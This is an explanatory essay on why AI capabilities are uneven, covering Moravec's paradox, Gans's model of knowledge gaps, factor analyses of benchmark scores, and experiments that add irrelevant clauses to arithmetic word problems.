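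Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation. Animals have had up to a billion years to become good at sensing and moving, and large parts of the human brain do this work unconsciously, so it feels easy. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are still bad at it, so it feels hard, although Moravec thought it was "not all that intrinsically difficult". On this account, how hard a task feels reflects how well evolution has equipped the brain for it, and is a poor guide to how much computation the task needs.

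Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, compared calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool. A person must concentrate to calm the whole pool before the ripples show, while a machine can make the same ripples in a shallow pan. His favourite example was arithmetic. William Shanks spent several years calculating 707 digits of π by hand, published them in 1873, and got every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a new computer produced more than a billion digits as part of its testing. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec estimated that the average computer was a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times worse at perception, movement and the common sense that goes with them.

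Moravec held roughly the opposite of the missing-ingredient view. In a 1997 passage reproduced in *AI: The Great Flood*, he described human competence as a landscape with lowlands such as arithmetic and mountain peaks such as hand-eye coordination and social interaction. He wrote that the potential of computers extends uniformly over all tasks, while people's abilities are lopsided, strong in what mattered for survival and weak elsewhere. This lopsidedness in people is the core of the human-comparison explanation.

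Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, attributed the weak areas of AI to a shortage of computing power. He argued that AI's performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. He estimated that chess machines had reached world-champion level with about a thirtieth of a human brain's processing power. He took this to fit his estimate of the brain's power, since Garry Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of about a thirtieth. This support is thin, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency independently. Moravec used the argument to forecast that as general-purpose computers became more powerful, they would begin to match people in more of the common skills.

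The order in which machines have improved only partly fits Moravec's argument. Household robots still lag badly, as he would have expected. But networks could name the objects in photographs more than a decade before any reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad, even though he had rated machines level with people at theorem proving in 1991.

### Narayanan's objection

Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who wrote *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would rate a sample of tasks by how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one rating against the other. The sample is hard to choose. Countless tasks are easy for both, such as measuring an image's brightness or playing tic-tac-toe, and programmers solve them daily without anyone commenting. Countless others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices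 or reading undeciphered scripts, and few serious researchers work on them. Researchers talk about the remaining tasks, which are easy for one and hard for the other. Some of these, such as playing football, are easy for people and make good research targets because they are plainly possible. Others, such as searching the web, are easy for machines and make valuable products.

A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Of 100 tasks, 25 fall in each of the four groups, so how hard a task is for people gives no information about how hard it is for machines. If researchers discuss every task on which people and machines differ, but only one in five of the rest, they discuss 50 of the first kind and 10 of the second. Among these 60 tasks, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines is −0.67, although it is zero in the full set.

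Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s planner that could work out how to stack blocks. Such programs work in closed domains, where someone has specified all the rules, but break down in open ones, where reasoning needs common sense. Common sense is supposed to be hard for machines, so reasoning in general was never easy for them. Narayanan speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill, and that it can't be learned without the older abilities it depends on.

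His other example is vision, which people cited as proof of the paradox until 2012, when researchers made an advance by running old ideas on graphics processors. This is a good argument against the popular saying, which gave no reason to expect that vision would soon improve, but a weaker one against Moravec, who had expected perception to improve once there was enough computing power.

The selection problem is the part of this objection that matters most to the dispute about missing ingredients, because the lists of low points used as evidence are usually compiled by people looking for surprises. The objection doesn't explain away any single failure, and it doesn't show that the true correlation is zero, since nobody has measured it. Drawing tasks at random from an official catalogue of what people do in their jobs might give a fairer sample, though it would leave out things nobody is paid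 to do, such as finding one's way across a crowded room.

### Four causes that need no missing faculty

Narayanan suggests that AI may lag in law because nobody can mark millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately, the way software can mark chess games. Medicine may lag because doctors' own knowledge is limited. Toner gives a fuller account along these lines, with four causes that could keep AI uneven for a long time.

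One factor in this unevenness is how easily people can check success. Toner gives the example of planning a child's summer. A parent has to weigh day camps against sleepaway camps, read reviews, check which camps are accredited and find out where the child's friends are going. None of this takes great intellect, but it is hard to say what a reward signal for it would look like.

Another is whether someone can put the context into text. A programmer can paste a whole code base into a model's input, but in her example of a university's finances, much of what matters isn't written down.

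The presence of adversaries matters too. When a scientist uses AI with a few graduate students, everyone involved wants it to succeed. On an open web service, customers and hackers may hide instructions in the text the model reads, which is called prompt injection. Military systems face opponents with strong reasons to make them fail.

Finally, desk jobs involve more physical work than people tend to assume. An event planner can do most of the job online but does it better after walking through the venue. In some kinds of materials research, machines can already mix a compound and measure its density or transparency. Toner's husband, a chemist, does a different kind, in which he builds a part in the machine shop, finds that it doesn't quite work, and tries to see why. A senior colleague could in principle advise him by video, so the advice counts as a "cognitive" task. Toner doubts that an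 AI system would advise him well without the colleague's decades of handling equipment.

One way to judge whether such a failure points to a missing faculty is to ask whether a capable person in the same position would also fail. Someone who had only the written guidance, some of it out of date, would also mismanage the university's finances, so to that extent the AI system's failure is not evidence about its intelligence. The same holds for being deceived, since con artists fool people too. Failures of checking are different, because parents plan summers tolerably well without having practised on thousands of graded plans, and critics can fairly argue that these failures point to something missing.

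Toner doesn't claim that any of the four is permanent. She thinks lasting unevenness is compatible with AI eventually overtaking people at most or all things. She compares the process to hot and cold fluid mixing, where the temperature evens out in the end but swirls of hot and cold remain for a long time.

Like its rivals, this account is too easy to apply after a failure, because nearly every task is a little hard to check, a little undocumented or a little physical. A proper test would rate tasks on all four causes before looking at how AI does on them. Some failures also fit none of the four. The question about driving or walking to the repair shop involves no adversary, its answer is easy to check, and it contains everything the model needs except one everyday fact. The four causes explain gaps between fields of work better than they explain an isolated mistake like that.

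### Gans's model of knowledge with gaps

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* is about isolated mistakes. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, imagines every possible task as a point on a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task is a number that varies randomly along the line, but gradually, so neighbouring tasks have similar answers and distant ones may not. The system has the correct answers for some randomly scattered tasks. For a task between two of these, it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the other.

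In this model, a straight line is the best guess anyone could make from the known points. How far off it is likely to be depends on where the task lies. If the nearest known points are at a and b, the expected squared error for a task at x is

σ² = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. It peaks at 0.5 in a gap 2 units wide and at 2 in a gap 8 units wide. The average error across a gap is one-sixth of the gap's width.

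The gaps matter more than a simple average suggests, because a task is more likely to land in a wide gap than in a narrow one. Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The spans average 5 metres, but someone walking across covers 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the span underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

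When the known points lie at random, with an average of λ points per unit of length, the effect is exactly a doubling. The average distance from a task to the nearest known point on each side is 1/λ, so the gap around a task is 2/λ wide on average, compared with 1/λ for all gaps. The expected error also doubles, from 1/(6λ) to 1/(3λ).

Extra knowledge helps very differently depending on where it goes. The table applies Gans's formulas to the bridge.

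| Change to each 10-metre stretch | Spans in metres | Average span | Average span underfoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 8 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Twice as many supports, in the same proportions | 1, 1, 4, 4 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| One more support, in the short span | 1, 1, 8 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| One more support, in the long span | 2, 4, 4 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

A benchmark that sampled each span once would give the last two bridges the same score, though people crossing them would notice a large difference. One well-placed support also achieves nearly as much as two that keep the old proportions, which is why targeted training can look so effective compared with general growth.

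Gans finds that a larger system is just as uneven, in relative terms, as a smaller one. In the model, growth is an increase in λ, which lowers the error at every task or at worst leaves it unchanged. But all the gaps shrink in proportion, so the wide ones remain just as wide relative to the average. Similarly, if the number of supports doubles, a walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer spans. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise.

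The paper's own formulas give a less discouraging result. If a user can tolerate errors as large as the system's current average, about 39% of tasks exceed that limit. Doubling the number of known points cuts the share to about 12%, and doubling it again cuts it to about 1%. The relative shape of the errors stays the same, but almost none of them exceed what this user can tolerate. In this model, failures persist only if users keep asking for more as the system grows, or if some regions of the line get few new points however many are added in total. Gans mentions the second possibility as an extension, and it is close to the uneven-training explanation.

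In Gans's model, spending more computation on each question evens out the profile, which growth alone doesn't do. The computation provides an extra, imperfect clue to the answer. If the clue's own error is 1, the error in the middle of the narrow gap falls from 0.5 to 0.33, and in the middle of the wide one from 2 to 0.67, so the wide gap's error goes from four times the narrow gap's to twice. This depends on the clue being independent of what the system already believed, so a model that repeats the same misunderstanding at greater length gains nothing.

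The doubling of the typical gap also depends on how people use the system, since Gans assumes that their tasks fall evenly along the line. In a related paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), he gives the general condition: losses in use exceed losses on a benchmark exactly when an organisation's most frequent tasks are the ones the system handles worst. Users who learn where the gaps are and avoid them will do better than the benchmark. They may also go on believing in a gap after it has closed, because they no longer give the system those tasks.

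Gans's model proves that a system whose only defect is patchy knowledge can produce jagged results. The system follows the same sensible rule on every task, and succeeds or fails depending on how close the task is to cases it knows. But Gans assumes that the correct answers drift randomly from one task to the next, so there are no rules to discover. Neither a person nor a machine could do better than guess from the nearest known cases. Arithmetic does have rules, and someone who understands addition can add numbers far from any they have seen. A critic who thinks current systems can't find such rules, and only fill in between examples, can accept the model as a description of that defect.

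### Needing separate training as the defect itself

The critics' best answer to all the explanations that blame data is to accept that each weakness comes from its own gap in training, and that developers can close the gap by training on that kind of task. The critics can then argue that a system that has to practise every skill lacks the ability to acquire new ones. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours and doesn't need a separate course for each make of car. Chollet built his tests around this distinction between having skills and being able to acquire them.

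The critics' answer is strong because the evidence for uneven training also fits their view. When developers repair failures one at a time, supporters of uneven training see confirmation, while critics see a system that would have corrected itself if it generalized as people do. Both sides expect the same repairs, so repairs of this kind can't decide between the two explanations.

Defenders have two replies. One, which borrows from Moravec, is that people start with what evolution gave their brains, so counting only the hours a teenager spends learning to drive leaves out most of the preparation. This is a fair point about how to compare learners, but it explains where the human advantage comes from, and the critic's argument requires only that machines lack that advantage.

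The other reply is that people need separate training too. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise judging the areas of rectangles, and found that they improved much less at judging areas of other sizes or shapes. On this view, people and machines differ only in degree, so the critics have to make a quantitative claim, that a system needs far more practice than a person to learn each new skill and that far less of that practice carries over to other skills.

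*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* defines carry-over between two abilities by comparing the directions in which small changes to a network's connections would improve each one most. The measure is the cosine of the angle between those directions. At 1, any small change that improves one ability improves the other. At 0, the abilities are unrelated, and below 0, training one damages the other. The paper is mainly theoretical, and it states that there is no single correct way to decide what counts as an ability. But its definition shows that "needs separate training" can be a measurable property of a system.

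When the claim is stated as an amount, it can also be tested from the outside. Researchers could invent a game or notation that is absent from all training data, give people and models the same instructions and number of practice rounds, and compare how quickly each improves. They could also train a model on one of ten related skills and measure how much of the gain carries over to the other nine. They would first have to decide which skills count as related, how much practice each side may have, and how small a gap between people and models would count against the critics. They should also repeat the tests on several generations of models. If carry-over increases steadily with broader training, the shortfall was in the training. If it stays flat while everything else improves, and rises only when someone changes the method, that is close to the sharp observation described earlier.

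Skills that no developer can train directly would make an especially good test. Planning summer camps, Toner's example, is one such skill, provided that nobody finds a way to grade the plans. If models get better at such tasks while their developers train them on mathematics and code, the improvement must have come from something other than practice at those tasks. But it is hard to be sure that developers haven't trained a skill directly, since companies rarely publish everything they train on and can pay people to write and grade examples of nearly anything.

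The same secrecy lets critics make their claim impossible to refute. If a model fails a new task, they can say it lacks the general ability. If it succeeds after practice, they can say the developers trained it on that skill, and if it succeeds without practice, that the trillions of words in its training data must have included something similar enough to copy. Someone who reasons this way would hold the same view after any result, so no result should count as evidence for it. Some suspicion of hidden training is reasonable, and test-setters should check for it, but they should use checks that a model could pass.

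Those who explain the unevenness by uneven training can do the same thing in reverse, by answering every failure with "not enough data there yet". Before anyone supplies the data, they need to estimate how much a skill should require, just as Papert needed to give an estimate for the size of machines.

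## Statistical studies of whether a model's abilities rise together

Karpathy's claim that people's abilities are highly correlated reflects one of the best-established findings in psychology. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers have since run the same kind of analysis on language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. In most of these studies, scores on different tests are more strongly correlated among models than among people. Models can still be jagged, because the analysis compares them with one another and reveals little about how uneven any one model's abilities are.

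### The general factor in people

Scores on two different mental tests typically correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023). Psychologists use factor analysis to estimate how much of this pattern a single dimension could explain. The scores below are made up.

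| Student | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shape puzzles | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18 | 14 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Ben | 16 | 12 | 16 | 1.1 |
| Chloe | 14 | 16 | 13 | 1.1 |
| Dev | 12 | 10 | 4 | −1.4 |
| Eva | 10 | 8 | 7 | −1.8 |

The calculation first rescales each test to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because otherwise the puzzles, which have the widest spread of scores, would count for most. Vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.7, and each correlates with the puzzles at 0.6. The calculation then finds the weighted sum of the three tests that varies most from student to student, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The best weights are 0.59, 0.59 and 0.56, so the general score in the last column is almost a plain average. It accounts for 76% of the variation in the table. If the three tests were unrelated, no such sum could account for more than a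 third.

Strictly speaking, this is principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis. Factor analysis excludes variation unique to a single test, so it usually attributes a somewhat smaller share of the variation to the general factor. In people, the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in test scores.

If every pair of k tests correlates at r, the first component's share is

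share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

For twelve tests that correlate at 0.47, the formula gives 51%. A share means little unless the number of tests is known, since five unrelated tests give 20% and twenty give 5%.

People can have different strengths even when there is a strong general factor. For example, Ana, Ben and Chloe could have the same general score, while Ana comes top in vocabulary, Ben in puzzles and Chloe in arithmetic.

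Test scores that rise together are also compatible with the absence of any general ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates the statistical pattern, which is well established, from the claim that a single capacity in the mind causes it. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that overlap between tests could produce the pattern. If the mind has thousands of small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on a random half of them, any two tests will have about half their abilities in common and correlate at about 0.5, which is roughly what psychologists observe.

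### General factors in language models

The first factor analyses of language models found different numbers of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, covered 29 models and 27 tasks and identified three factors, which the team called reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. Ilić and Gignac instead found one dominant factor. In the published version of their study, they started with 3,862 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The average correlation between their twelve tests was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. They had also expected four narrower abilities, such as reasoning and mathematical knowledge, but the data supported only one, a blend of reading and factual knowledge.

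They suggested several reasons the factor was stronger than in people. A model doesn't get tired or anxious, and many of the tests had hundreds of questions, so chance affected the scores less. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human figure. The tests were also more alike than those in a full intelligence test. For example, none involved spatial ability.

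Later studies found a general factor too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. The paper presents this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, because many seem to measure much the same thing.

Krakauer gathered scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the possible scores were missing. Among the 19 models with complete scores on five of the benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. He then split the models by release date and used four benchmarks. The first component's share was 92% for the eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for the seven released in the following months, and 64% for four released from September 2024 on, when developers began to sell models trained to reason at length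 before answering. Krakauer takes the fall as a sign that models are specializing.

Four models are too few to support that conclusion, as he partly concedes. They can differ in only three independent ways, so the first component must account for at least a third of the variation, whatever their scores. Scores were also approaching the benchmarks' maximum. When every model gets nearly everything right, the remaining differences are largely noise, so correlations fall even if no model has specialized.

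Another of his findings largely results from how he calculated it. After he removed the general score from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concluded that the general factor had been hiding specialized groups. His general score is nearly a plain average, and subtracting a model's average from its five scores leaves five numbers that add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with PhD-level science questions (+0.59), and school word problems with short programming tasks (+0.53).

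### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different benchmarks. Benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, correlated at 0.79, and those in different categories at 0.68. Because the rankings agree well, Epoch combines the benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index included 41 benchmarks by June 2026.

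The index solves a practical problem. Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so old and new models have rarely taken the same ones. Schools face a similar difficulty when pupils sit different exams, and the index borrows a formula from educational testing, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A computer searches for the values of all three that best fit the known scores. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but α is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model that moves from 140 to 150 should therefore rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

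A single number for each model predicts its benchmark scores quite well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted an earlier version of this method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. Ho and colleagues wrote that a single number obviously can't capture a model's capabilities, and that they used one because it was the simplest place to start.

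Some of the variation that a single overall score doesn't capture comes from differences between companies. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to scores on benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variation, less than in the other studies and close to the figure for people. The range of tests may explain this, since it included video, office work on a computer and a factory-building game. Epoch also had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models.

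The second component was barely larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at long computer tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared Claude models' results in each field with their overall index. Through most generations, the models have done better in software than their index would predict. Their shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since the two newest models compared, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, had mathematics scores within a point of their overall index.

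### Why scores rise together

Epoch describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look roughly the same. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and whatever improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Epoch takes Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

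Scores also rise together simply because large, recent models do better at nearly everything than small, old ones. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general score and its number of parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in the network. Squaring that gives 0.29, so by this measure size accounts for less than a third of the variation in general score. But the number of parameters is a crude measure of what a developer spends on a model, and it omits the amount and quality of the training data.

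Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below it. The five benchmarks still correlated at 0.71 on average, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. So progress over time explains only part of the general factor. However, his correction doesn't remove the effect of size differences between models released at the same time.

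Shared training material could produce the same result. The internet text that large developers all use mixes law, chemistry, history and code. A model that learns more from it improves at all of these subjects, even if they have nothing in common inside the network. Thomson's argument applies here, with passages of text in place of his small abilities.

Even if a general factor reflected a single ability, it could not show whether that ability has gaps. Suppose three models solve 50%, 70% and 90% of a set of competition problems, and 10%, 20% and 30% of a set of questions about household objects that nearly every adult gets right. The scores on the two sets have a correlation of exactly 1, and one factor accounts for all the variation. Yet all three models do far worse on the household questions than on the competition problems.

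The analysis misses this because its first step is to subtract each test's average, which removes any weakness that all the models share. If they all scored zero on the household questions, there would be no variation left to analyse. The Epoch index has the same limitation because, as Epoch points out, it reflects how hard tasks are for AI systems, not for people. A benchmark that children find easy and models fail is just rated as difficult. None of these studies could therefore detect an ingredient that every current model lacks. They can't count against the missing-ingredient explanation, and a strong general factor doesn't support it either.

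### A score for each ability

Researchers need a standard other than the models themselves to see a weakness that all models share. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency" of such a person. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from decades of factor analyses.

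The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and narrow abilities below those. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad areas, gave each 10% of the total, and divided each area's points among smaller parts. General knowledge, for instance, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth 2% each. The definition describes tasks rather than listing fixed questions, and anyone can check by hand whether a system can do the tasks. It leaves out physical skills such as movement and touch.

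| Area | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Facts and common sense | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From decoding words to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit can't solve | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
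| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new memories. The memory tests include recalling a story or a sequence after a delay and applying a user's corrections consistently over time. In systems like these, the network's connection strengths stay fixed while people use it, so whatever a user tells the system is lost afterwards unless other software saves it as text and feeds it back in later.

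Of all the scores in the table, this zero looks most like a missing faculty, and it matches the view that models lack continual learning. The score stayed at zero while the total more than doubled, as one would expect if more training of the usual kind doesn't supply the ability. But GPT-4 also scored zero on reasoning, vision and hearing, and two years later GPT-5 scored 7, 4 and 6 points on them. A zero in one model is therefore weak evidence that the next will lack the ability. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, so its 57% doesn't measure the systems of 2026.

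The total also depends on the choice to weight the abilities equally, so the separate scores are more useful than the sum. Without memory storage, GPT-5 would have 57 of 90 points, or 63%. If memory storage counted for half of the total, GPT-5 would get 32%. A system that could never learn anything new could still reach 90% on the published scale, though it couldn't do many jobs.

### Tests made for people

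Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist who wrote The Yale Review's essay on jagged intelligence, objects to giving machines tests that psychologists and examiners designed for people. Such tests rest on unstated assumptions, such as that the test-taker hasn't memorized large parts of the internet. A law graduate who passes the bar exam probably has many skills that the exam doesn't cover, because people can rarely pass without them. A language model might pass without them, so the same score may predict much less about what it can do.

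Some intelligence tests are also scored on the assumption that someone who answers harder questions would get the easier ones right, which does not hold for uneven models. An examiner may start an adult partway through and give credit for the earlier, easier questions. This saves time with people, who seldom fail easy questions after answering harder ones. A model that proves theorems but miscounts letters would receive credit for questions it might have got wrong.

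The objection applies most directly to *A Definition of AGI*, which adapts human tests, but it doesn't affect all of the paper's scores equally. Memorized text can make a model look better than it is at vocabulary or reasoning puzzles, but it can't help much with remembering a story the examiner has just made up. So the zero for memory storage is among the more reliable results, while the full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing could be somewhat inflated.

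There is some evidence that scores on AI benchmarks predict performance elsewhere. Ho and colleagues compared their single capability number with time horizons, the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. The number accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Both measures rise with release date, so they match partly because newer models are better. The result also concerns averages, which are not enough for someone who relies on a model for one particular task.

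### Similar profiles in different systems

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, tried to measure separate abilities without relying on small psychological tests, whose questions may be in the training data. They took 19,535 questions from 22 existing collections, most of them AI benchmarks. Two language models rated each question from 0 to 5 on how much it demands of each ability. Prunty and colleagues dropped two abilities on which the models disagreed and merged the rest into eight groups.

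They compare their method to the high jump. Knowing that an athlete clears 85% of jumps isn't much use without knowing the heights of the bars, but an athlete who reliably clears two metres will probably fail at three. A statistical model uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate the height each system can clear for each ability. It assumes that whether a system answers a question correctly depends mostly on its weakest ability relative to what the question demands.

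Prunty and colleagues profiled three of Google's Gemini models and three of OpenAI's. The models differed in overall level, but their profiles had much the same shape. The estimates below are averages over the six models and are given as natural logarithms, so a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7.

| Ability | Estimated level | Correct answers on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowledge of facts) | 5.59 | 59.0% |
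| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Episodic memory (memory of events) | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning (finding means to an end) | 1.22 | 56.8% |
| Object permanence (objects persist when out of sight) | 0.29 | 45.8% |

The estimate for factual knowledge is 3.6 units above the one for planning, a factor of about 37, but the percentages of correct answers in the other column differ by less than two points. Only object permanence has a clearly lower percentage as well as a low estimate. The mismatch between the columns isn't necessarily a mistake. Nearly every question needs language and some factual knowledge, so the percentages for those abilities are just the percentage for the whole test. To separate the abilities, the statistical model has to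 use the ratings to check which kinds of demand go with failure, so the profile depends heavily on whether the ratings are right.

The ratings make it hard to compare one ability with another. A 4 for planning and a 4 for language both mean a high demand, but Prunty and colleagues don't claim that the two are equally high. If the scale for planning is stricter, every system will look weak at planning. Prunty and colleagues had a rough idea of what share of people could meet each level, but they leave testing people on the same scale to future work. Until someone does this, the scales could account for part of the pattern of strengths and weaknesses that the systems share. Comparing systems on the same ability avoids this problem.

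If the shape is real, it could have come from the training data. Text contains many facts and conversations, but people seldom write down that a cup is still in the cupboard after the door closes, because every reader knows it. Both companies' models would then have the same gap. A lack of experience with physical objects would also produce it, and so would a general inability to track a changing situation. The similarity alone can't show which explanation is right, as with any weakness common to all large developers' models.

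Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 for planning, while the next best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 2.37. Yet object permanence and instrumental reasoning remained among Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakest abilities. If a single missing faculty explained the weakness in all three abilities, they should have improved together. The result fits better with separate gaps that close at different times, though this is only one model, and the estimates for these three abilities are the hardest to tell apart statistically. A system trained very differently, such as mainly on video or by acting in a simulated world, would provide stronger evidence. If it were good at object permanence and poor at facts, the pattern of strengths and weaknesses that current models share would be largely a product of the text they are trained on.

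## Experiments that change easy problems slightly

A benchmark score shows how often a model is right, but not whether it is right for a good reason. In her Yale Review essay, Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately. Photographs of malignant lesions often included a ruler, and the network was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if a ruler was beside it. Psychologists who study babies and animals face the same problem and spend years learning to design control experiments that expose such shortcuts. Mitchell writes that AI researchers have not generally adopted these methods.

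In the simplest experiment of this sort with language models, researchers take a problem that a model solves, change a detail that shouldn't matter to anyone who understands the problem, and compare the model's scores on the two versions. If the score falls, the model was probably relying on something other than what makes the answer correct. This inference is only safe if people do well on the altered version, because a change that looks harmless to the researchers may confuse people too.

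### Irrelevant clauses in school arithmetic

The best-known experiment of this kind used GSM8K, a benchmark of more than 8,000 word problems for schoolchildren that need only basic arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, especially when the numbers changed.

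The researchers, most of whom worked at Apple, then added a clause to each question that did not affect the answer. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

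For comparison, Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the questions harder by adding one or two clauses that affected the answer, such as a further discount on a long phone call. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | New names and numbers | One relevant clause added | Two relevant clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
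| o1-mini | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3 mini | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

All six models lost more accuracy when one irrelevant clause was added to a problem than when two relevant ones were, so the extra work of a harder problem can't explain the drop. The extra length doesn't seem to matter much either. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), padding similar questions with neutral filler lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points.

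Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to help the models by showing them eight solved versions of the same question before the altered one. This made little difference to most models, though a few weaker ones improved a lot. The researchers concluded that current models could not reason logically and were copying the steps of solutions in their training data. Word problems in textbooks rarely contain a number that the pupil doesn't need, so a model trained on them could easily learn to use every number.

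Children acquire this habit too. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told 97 primary school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them combined the numbers and gave an age. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they would not expect a pupil who really understood mathematics to do better or worse when only the names change, but they didn't test this on pupils.

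The first part of the study, on names and numbers, has held up poorly. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that does not treat 50 variants of one problem as 50 independent tests. Only 8 of the 20 showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder, and adjusting for this removed the effect in half of those 8. Długosz and colleagues did not study the irrelevant clauses, where GPT-4o's 32-point drop is much too large to be chance.

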